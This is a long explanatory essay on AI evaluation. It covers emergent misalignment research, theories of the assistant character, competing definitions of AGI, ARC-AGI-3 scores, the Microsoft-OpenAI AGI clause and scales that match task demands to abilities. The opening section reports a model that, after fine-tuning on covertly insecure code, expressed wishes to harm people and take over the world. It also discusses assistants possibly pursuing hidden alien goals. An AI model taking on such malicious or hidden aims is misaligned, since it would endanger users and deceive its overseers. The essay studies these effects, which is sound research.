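In an experiment reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took a language model that already worked as an assistant and trained it further on simple programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The training examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the future of humanity. Yet the model afterwards answered some questions unrelated to programming by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

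According to Marks and colleagues, training changed what the model predicts about the assistant's character. An assistant who secretly puts flaws into someone's code is more likely to be malicious, and malicious people tend to say malicious things on other subjects too.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how this could work. Suppose that a model initially gives a 95 per cent probability to a careful assistant and 5 per cent to a saboteur. A careful assistant writes unsafe code by accident 2 per cent of the time, while a saboteur does it 60 per cent of the time. After one example of unsafe code, the probability of a saboteur is

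(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.61.

The numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not support the strict form of this idea, in which training only revises such probabilities. But the calculation is useful for predicting what happens when the user has asked for unsafe code, perhaps to teach a class about security. A careful assistant and a saboteur will both provide it, so the example is no evidence of which one is writing, and the probability of a saboteur should stay at 5 per cent.

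Experiments have confirmed the prediction. When researchers trained models on the same unsafe code but changed the user's messages to ask for it, the broad change in behaviour did not appear. This is good evidence against the simpler explanation that learning to write bad code had damaged the model in some general way.

Another explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that harmful texts of different kinds may have something in common, so training on one kind may make a model more likely to produce the others. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that fits this explanation. It became stronger in versions of the model with emergent misalignment, and when the researchers strengthened or weakened it, the bad behaviour increased or decreased. But the pattern also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, so the finding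 also fits an explanation based on character.

Another experiment helps to separate the two. Researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it then wrote that the United States had 38 states, which was true for part of the late nineteenth century. Old bird names aren't harmful, so a general tendency towards harmful text can't explain the result. A model portraying a nineteenth-century writer might well use those names and make that claim. Training may instead have strengthened a general association with that period, but that explanation is close to what Marks and colleagues mean by selecting a character.

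These experiments show that narrow training can change an assistant's behaviour in many other situations, and that the wording of the request affects how far the change spreads. Describing this as a change of character has helped researchers predict it. The experiments do not show whether the model contains anything like a personality that persists between conversations.

### Is there anything behind the character?

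Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that wears the assistant as a mask and pursues alien goals. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches among characters, for instance to keep users talking, even though none of the characters has that aim.

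One of their experiments is evidence against the simplest form of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. Heads means a harmless question about dice, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the assistant's. Claude continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. A pure text predictor should give the two nearly equal chances, and the model did not show this preference before post-training.

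So the assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the assistant's. Post-training may have made pleasant outcomes more probable everywhere, which would explain this without a hidden monster. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence so far strongly favours any of these views. They also expect that much heavier reinforcement learning could make assistants less like characters from human text, although they hadn't noticed this during 2025.

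### Writing the character on purpose

If models fill gaps in a character from existing text, developers can try to leave fewer gaps. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character the company wants and treats Claude as a new kind of entity. Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new archetype, since many fictional AIs, such as HAL and the Terminator, are dangerous. They want assistants to have traits that few human or fictional characters share, such as comfort with being switched off, or working with many copies of themselves.

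Some experiments suggest that a written description can influence a model's behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. However, answering in German is much easier to describe and check than being comfortable with being switched off. A model could also learn to say it is comfortable without acting that way.

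In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist likewise wants developers to write a complete character and let helpfulness follow from it, rather than train for helpfulness separately. Users could then predict what an assistant would refuse to do, as they can with a person they know well. One commenter replied that developers had kept their description short because they felt entitled to rule out obviously bad behaviour, but not to decide for everyone what a new person should be like. A fuller description would leave less to chance and give its writers more influence over everyone who uses the assistant.

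It is also hard to tell whether an invented character is coherent. Another commenter proposed using a real person for comparison. Developers could train one model to answer consistently with the writings of Abraham Lincoln, whose character was at least coherent enough to exist in a real person, and another to follow an invented description. If the second model had problems that the Lincoln model lacked, the developers could suspect that the description was at fault.

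## Artificial general intelligence as the current human standard

A developer who writes a character for an assistant decides what sort of person it should resemble. Developers who say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI) compare machines with people by what they can do. AGI is now the most prominent form of the human standard. Like any other comparison with people, a definition of AGI must specify which people to compare machines with, in which respects, under which conditions, who judges, and what threshold the machine must reach.

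Definitions of artificial general intelligence have not always referred to people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could take over work that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 the AI researcher Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the term as the title of a book. The book's definition did not mention people and covered systems that understand and control themselves to a reasonable degree, solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones.

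In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, meaning every environment a computer could simulate. They thought human intelligence was far too limited to be the standard. Most later definitions have still gone back to using humans as the standard, including the one that Legg and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2026.

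### Three definitions and their humans

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same wording in an archived copy from March 2019. The definition compares machines with humans at paid work and gives a rough threshold, but it leaves open whether a system has to beat the average worker or the best one, and whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. The work being measured can also change as machines improve. Once a machine can translate a letter for a fraction of a penny, people pay much less for translation, so it makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work.

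Small differences in wording can greatly change expert forecasts about AI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites forecasts that give a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2047. The experts did not give full automation of labour a 50% chance until 2116.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a way to score progress towards AGI, which they define as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI. The paper's 33 signatories include Brynjolfsson, Omohundro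 and Bengio, who disagree about much else.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
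| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's zero for memory storage means it could not retain what it learned from one session to the next, such as the plot of a novel a user showed it the day before. Developers often work around this by giving a model very long documents to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

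The scoring method specifies the abilities more clearly than the well-educated adult who is supposed to have them. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they want abilities that well-educated people often have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. They add that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which a college degree does not guarantee. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and a calculus problem. Plenty of graduates would miss at least one of these, so the adult in the definition is partly idealised. Giving the whole battery to a few hundred graduates would show how idealised. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing proposals, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

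Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't set fixed questions either. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available, so two careful graders can reach different totals. The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models have no score from the test's designers.

Adding up the points also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory at all, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the arithmetic instead. It uses generalised means,

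M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where the *s* are the ten scores and a smaller *p* gives more influence to the low ones. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57 per cent. With *p* = ½ it gets about 49. As *p* approaches zero its score falls to zero, because one of the ten abilities is missing altogether. Averaged over a range of values of *p*, GPT-5's score is about 24 per cent. The choice between 57 and 24 depends on how far one ability can stand in for another, which is something to find out by putting systems to work.

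Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind specify the human comparison group in more detail. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on many unpublished tasks for each faculty and have an independent third party check the results. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The resulting capability profile would show what percentage of these adults the system outperforms in each faculty.

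This fills in most of what the charter leaves open, but the framework does not specify which country the sample should represent or the percentile at which a system becomes an AGI. It is also still a plan. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the profiles Burnell and colleagues publish are of hypothetical systems.

Their reading of the profiles subtly idealises the human. They describe a system that beats the median in all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample, but the half it beats differs from one faculty to the next. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be larger, but still well below half. Any sample that researchers could feasibly test may contain no one in the top one per cent on all ten.

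### One invented system, three definitions

A hypothetical office program does highly paid desk work better than typical workers but can't lift anything. The tasks it does better than they do account for 55 per cent of all wages but only 42 per cent of hours worked. On the test designed by Hendrycks and colleagues, it scores full marks for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, 9 for reasoning, 8 for each of five other abilities, and 3 for long-term memory storage. Compared with DeepMind's sample, it ranks at the 35th percentile for learning and at the 60th or above for everything else.

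| Definition | Result for the invented program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, counting wages | Better than people at 55% of work | AGI |
| OpenAI's charter, counting hours | Better than people at 42% of work | Not AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 82 points out of 100 | Not AGI |
| Burnell and colleagues | Below the median in one faculty of ten | Less general than people |

Suppose that its engineers then improve its memory. It gains 4 points for storage and rises to the 55th percentile for learning. It is now above the human median in all ten of DeepMind's faculties, but its total of 86 points still doesn't make it an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Its share of paid work may not change, because its employers were already making up for its poor memory with written notes every morning.

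Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He applied several definitions of AGI to evidence from 2024 and 2025, and only the one based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a profile of mental abilities or on how efficiently a system learns did not, and he could not reach a verdict under the economic definition without evidence that the systems had replaced workers. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so the verdicts are tentative. But the definitions measure different things, so more evidence about a system will not always make them agree.

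### Has AGI arrived?

In early 2026 *Nature* published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks called "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of Jones and Bergen.) Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied there, and Marcus posted a longer version of the reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. According to the reply, Chen and colleagues rest much of their case on benchmarks and count success in the Turing test as evidence of AGI.

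The critics say that this changes the meaning of the term. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years before people began to weaken it. But definitions varied more than this account suggests. Gubrud's definition was about replacing human intelligence at work, and Legg and Hutter's covered far more than people can do. Aguilera Briones mentions a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The critics have a stronger case about the Turing test, which mainly measures human-like conversation.

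Another argument is that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. This does not show that the pigeons could reason about people in other ways. In a recent study by Loru and colleagues, language models and human evaluators often agreed about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

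These examples support the critics' warning about narrow tests, but not their wider objection to judging intelligence by behaviour. A researcher can find the limits of a pigeon's skill by giving it another task, and a test can score misplaced confidence because it is a form of behaviour. If a system did well on every such test, denying that it had the ability only because it worked differently from a person would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

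Their economic evidence is weaker. Two of the studies they cite on how many job tasks AI can do date from 2023, before the systems Chen and colleagues were writing about. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Even if he is right, the reason could be that firms are slow to adopt capable systems, as doctors were with MYCIN. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, deliberately left economic value out of their definition of AGI.

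### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 seems well suited to settling the argument about unfamiliar situations. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to explore and work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of 62.7 per cent in one test setup and 99.9 per cent in another.

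The setups differ in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but when both use the highest setting, the scores are 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, so nearly all of the gap remains.

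OpenAI had argued for the second kind of setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings were retained reasoning and condensed conversations, used with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. After Astra's launch, news outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 62.7 against 7.8 as the fair comparison and says that TNW's own launch coverage had got this wrong.

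The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because it treats them all alike. There is a good case for using the other setup to compare a model with people, since a person playing a game does not lose her train of thought between moves and have to recover it from her notes. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage under the Standard conditions anyway. Burnell and colleagues, who discuss the general problem, recommend testing a system with its built-in tools and giving the human participants the same ones. They admit that this has an odd consequence, similar to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

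ARC Prize's human baseline is unusually well documented. About 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for skill at puzzles, played the games. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because this leaves out people who gave up or failed, it is a stricter standard than the typical participant. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

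"As efficiently as a human" can also mean as cheaply as a human. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same amount would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. ARC Prize prefers to measure efficiency by counting actions, because they show how much experience a player needs to solve a game.

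The foundation called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its caution does not appear to be another case of the AI effect. The foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and a set of games can sample only a few.

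Other definitions give the score even less weight. Hendrycks and colleagues count this kind of puzzle under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10 of their 100 points. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at paid work. Marcus and his co-authors could dismiss ARC-AGI-3 as one more benchmark, though it meets their demand for novelty better than most. People who already thought in early 2026 that AGI had arrived had reached that view without this result. Astra's score is strong evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar games with less trial and error than most people need, but everyone in the dispute could accept that and still disagree about whether it makes Astra an AGI.

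### A contract that turned on the word

Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree on what AGI meant because, under their early arrangement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, a 2023 agreement said AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. This test is easy to check, but it no longer compares the systems with people. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

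Microsoft (2025) announced new terms on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several rights depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
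- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 either way, and would include models developed after AGI.

The panel was an improvement because it was not a party to the contract, whereas OpenAI would gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. But the announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same, but they again did not give the definition.

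Two months later they agreed on terms that did not use it. From April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will continue revenue-share payments through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone. The panel therefore lost its purpose within six months of the announcement. The companies may have had many commercial reasons for the change, but a date and a sum of money are also much harder to dispute than the arrival of AGI.

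### Are people general?

The definitions discussed so far assume that human intelligence is general. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) reject this assumption in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving about and understanding what they see, and that people seem general to themselves because they rarely notice the tasks they can't do.

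Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, yet he would lose to any good chess program, and such programs are no longer hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people as a whole are bad at it. If people can't adapt well even to a game they have studied for centuries, it makes little sense to use "general" to mean whatever people can do.

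LeCun made the argument publicly before the paper appeared. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis argued that a brain, like a general-purpose computer, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They respond that people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

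The objection that the learner in the reply is not a real person is correct, since a human with unlimited time and memory is highly idealised. But chess is a poor example for the claim that human intelligence is not general, because it shows how well people do one thing, not how many things they can learn. Human evolution did not depend on chess, yet Carlsen learned it, as other people learn plumbing or the violin. A generalist can lose to a specialist at every task and still be general. Echolocation is better evidence for the claim, because bats use it to find their way in the dark and people do it poorly at best.

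Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They say a good definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they reject seven definitions of AGI for failing at least one of these criteria. They do not test SAI against the same criteria in any detail.

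SAI avoids one inconsistency that the paper finds in AGI, because it doesn't claim to be general. But it keeps the human standard that the paper criticises. To judge whether a system exceeds people at chess, an evaluator must still choose whether to compare it with Carlsen or a club player. The definition is also in some tension with the paper's slogan that the AI which folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry, since a system that can adapt to any human task could learn both. One broad learner might produce many specialists, which would resolve the tension, but that learner would be general in much the sense that Chollet uses.

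Whether SAI is feasible depends on which tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues reject definitions that cover everything computable by citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. The theorem applies to learning as much as to performance, but it doesn't rule out SAI, which is limited to human tasks and useful ones. Nor does it rule out a definition of AGI limited to human tasks. But Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and say that the choice of definition hardly affects their argument. Without a definition, nobody can tell how many tasks outside the human range an SAI would have to learn, or whether any machine could learn them.

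The same gap makes SAI hard to assess. Suppose one system needs a day to learn each of ten tasks, and another learns nine of them in an hour each but never learns the tenth. Which adapts faster depends on how important the tenth task is. An evaluator also has to decide how well a system must do a task before it counts as learned, and how to allow for prior knowledge, since a model trained on thousands of chess books will seem to learn chess very quickly. Chollet's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues call the closest to theirs, accounts for prior knowledge and experience, but speed of learning alone does not.

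Speed of adaptation is still a reasonable thing to measure. ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to it on a fixed set of games, with a human median for comparison. But ARC Prize had to choose the tasks, define success and decide what people were allowed to use, and a definition of AGI requires the same choices.

### Whether to keep the term

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI even as a goal. Their 2025 position paper, *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*, argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus. Researchers with quite different aims appear to share one, so they put less effort into deciding which aims are worth pursuing. The paper recommends setting more specific goals and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing them. The history of the definitions supports the point about consensus, since a company that wants to automate paid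 work and a psychologist who wants to map a machine's memory use the same term for very different aims.

Burnell and colleagues would keep the term "artificial general intelligence" and make it measurable. They think a machine with all the cognitive abilities people have would be a historic event with countless uses, and that people therefore remain a key reference point. There is also a good practical reason to compare a system with people across many abilities. A user who relies on the system in situations nobody planned for needs to know whether it lacks something that nearly every adult has, and she can't learn this from a list of its achievements. The same argument gives less support to a single threshold, and Burnell and colleagues don't set one.

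*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the psychologists who have studied it in people. Psychologists can sum up a person's abilities in one number because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. For a machine, one number can hide large differences between abilities, such as GPT-5's scores of 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage.

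Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for one purpose and name other concerns separately. They use "Cyberwarfare AI" for an AI that could design and carry out attacks on power grids, "Pandemic AI" for one that could create a germ capable of causing a pandemic, and "Replacement AI" for one that does almost all work better and more cheaply than people. Some of these could arrive before AGI. A government worried about its power grid can therefore test directly for the ability to attack it, even in a system that falls short of AGI because it keeps no memory of earlier conversations.

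## Judging systems by their own capabilities and constraints

A government worried about its power grid knows which ability to test for. Most users of a language model can't be so specific, because they will ask it for more kinds of things than anyone can test in advance. Evaluators have often narrowed the choice of tests by asking which abilities matter most in people. They could instead start with how developers trained the system, a mathematical definition of intelligence, the demands of each task, or the time a task takes a skilled person.

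### Predicting behaviour from training

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, borrowed from cognitive science the method of understanding an intelligent system through the problems it developed to solve. They illustrated it with two birds. Clark's nutcracker, which buries thousands of seeds and finds them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on stored food. A biologist who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted this difference. McCoy and colleagues likewise asked what pressures had shaped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and focused on the most obvious one, long training in predicting the next word of internet text.

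They predicted that the models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They also predicted that the models would be right more often when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. They expected the probability of the question to matter too, but less.

Shift ciphers make a good test because anyone who can decode one by the obvious rule can decode another, whatever the message says. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People online often use a shift of 13 to hide the answer to a puzzle. A shift of two is no harder, but it is about 60 times rarer in internet text. Both models did much better with the shift of 13.

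To vary how probable the answers were, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the words in the altered sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was improbable. Its mistakes tended towards more familiar English, such as changing the invented name "Annathon" to "Annabeth".

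Bayes's rule helps to explain this. The most probable answer to a coded message is the one that maximises

P(message | answer) × P(answer).

For a perfect decoder, only one answer fits the message, so how common that answer is in English has no effect. With an imperfect decoder, several answers fit to some degree. Suppose the right sentence fits nine times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is twenty times as common in English. Multiplying fit by frequency then gives the wrong sentence the higher score, and a program that follows the probabilities will choose it.

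Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. It put a reversed list of words back in order 97 per cent of the time when the result was a probable sentence, but 53 per cent when it was not. Someone who tested only the familiar versions would have concluded that the model had a general skill.

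These figures are now out of date. The researchers asked for immediate answers, knowing that telling a model to work step by step could make it much more accurate. They claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for such models, not that any task is impossible. In 2024 the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before it answers. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable. A newer model that decodes every message correctly would not refute their prediction, which applies only where a model still makes mistakes.

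The method can help a tester find weaknesses by pointing to rare versions of common tasks, but it can't predict whether accuracy on them will be 13 per cent or 90. McCoy and colleagues also left out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because it was much shorter than the initial training. Developers have since expanded reinforcement learning, so anyone who repeats the analysis today also has to consider what that training rewards.

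### Measuring without people

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any system at all. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns their verbal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, which can be any system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment, μ, might be a maze or a game of chess, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total in each is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards, with more weight on simple environments. An environment that needs a 10-bit program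 has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits, about one in a million.

No computer can calculate this sum. It has infinitely many terms, and a tester can't in general calculate K for even one of them. To prove that a program is the shortest, the tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will run for a very long time and others forever, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can distinguish them. A tester can therefore find a short program for an environment but can't in general prove that it is the shortest.

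Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. Their approximation draws short programs at random, uses them as environments and averages the agent's rewards. The result depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Suppose one agent is perfect at game A and hopeless at game B, and another is the reverse. In a language where A takes 10 bits and B takes 12, the first agent scores four times as much as the second on these two games, and in a language where the lengths are swapped, the result is reversed.

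The preference for simple environments is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Under this weighting, a program that simulated a hospital's emergency department would be millions of bits long, so its weight in the sum would be practically zero, and an agent could harm every patient in the simulation while losing almost nothing from its score.

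Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that was formal, objective and usable as a test. Theirs is formal, but the choice of language makes it less objective, and nobody can apply it exactly. It can rank simple learning algorithms sensibly, which is some evidence that it captures part of what people mean by intelligence. But engineers can't use it to choose between two AI designs, as they could use the lift equation for aircraft.

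### Matching abilities to demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate tasks and systems on the same scales, so that an evaluator can compare what a task requires with what a system can do. They distinguish 18 demands. Eleven are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or recognising what one doesn't know, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a task is and how much material it involves. The amount of material matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one.

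Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, and every level has a written description and three sample questions. In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

GPT-4o applied the descriptions to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. As a check, five people rated a sample of the questions and then resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. By GPT-4o's ratings, one civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on nearly everything else, so a low score need not indicate poor logic.

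To measure a system, the researchers run it on the questions and work out, for each scale, how often it succeeds at each level. They use only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. The system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the percentage would fall below 40, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the model's success rate at each level would not change.

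A hospital could use such a capability profile to decide whether a program can check the drugs listed in patients' discharge letters. Suppose the task rates 3 for comprehension, 2 for quantities and 4 for medical knowledge, while the program's abilities are 4.5, 4 and 3.2. Only its medical knowledge falls short. If the other demands cause no trouble, a simple model of its chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d))),

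where *a* is the ability, *d* the demand, and *s* how steeply success falls as the demand rises. With *s* at 1.5, the chance is about 23 per cent. If the hospital gave the program a drug reference and this cut the demand for knowledge to 2, the chance would rise to about 86 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a profile is more useful than an average score. The hospital learns what is likely to go wrong and what might fix it.

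For their real predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each of 15 language models. Each program takes a question's ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that its model will answer correctly. They compared these programs with a language model trained to make the same predictions from the question's text. In the table, ranking is the percentage of the time that the predictor gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 50. The error is the typical gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual success rates. All figures are averages weighted toward the stronger models.

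| Questions to predict | Ranking, from ratings | Ranking, from text | Error, from ratings | Error, from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 84 | 84 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| New tasks | 81 | 79 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| New benchmarks | 75 | 69 | 3.7 | 12.1 |

The main advantage of the ratings is that they make the predicted chances of success more accurate, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on an answer. They don't help much in telling successes from failures, except on new benchmarks. Once the questions have ratings, training a predictor takes about four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model.

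The method worked less well on the kind of model that developers now build. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the ranking score fell from 85 on familiar tasks to 71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because too few of their questions were hard enough to make such models fail. They propose adding levels above 5, which today's systems would need. Their questions covered only text, and only about 300 tested the understanding of other minds.

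The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), it resolves the debate over whether AI can reason, because the two sides had used tests that demand very different levels of reasoning. That difference probably explains much of the disagreement, but some critics object to how the models reach their answers, and rating the questions could not settle that objection. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose a small set of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark.

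### People as a unit of time

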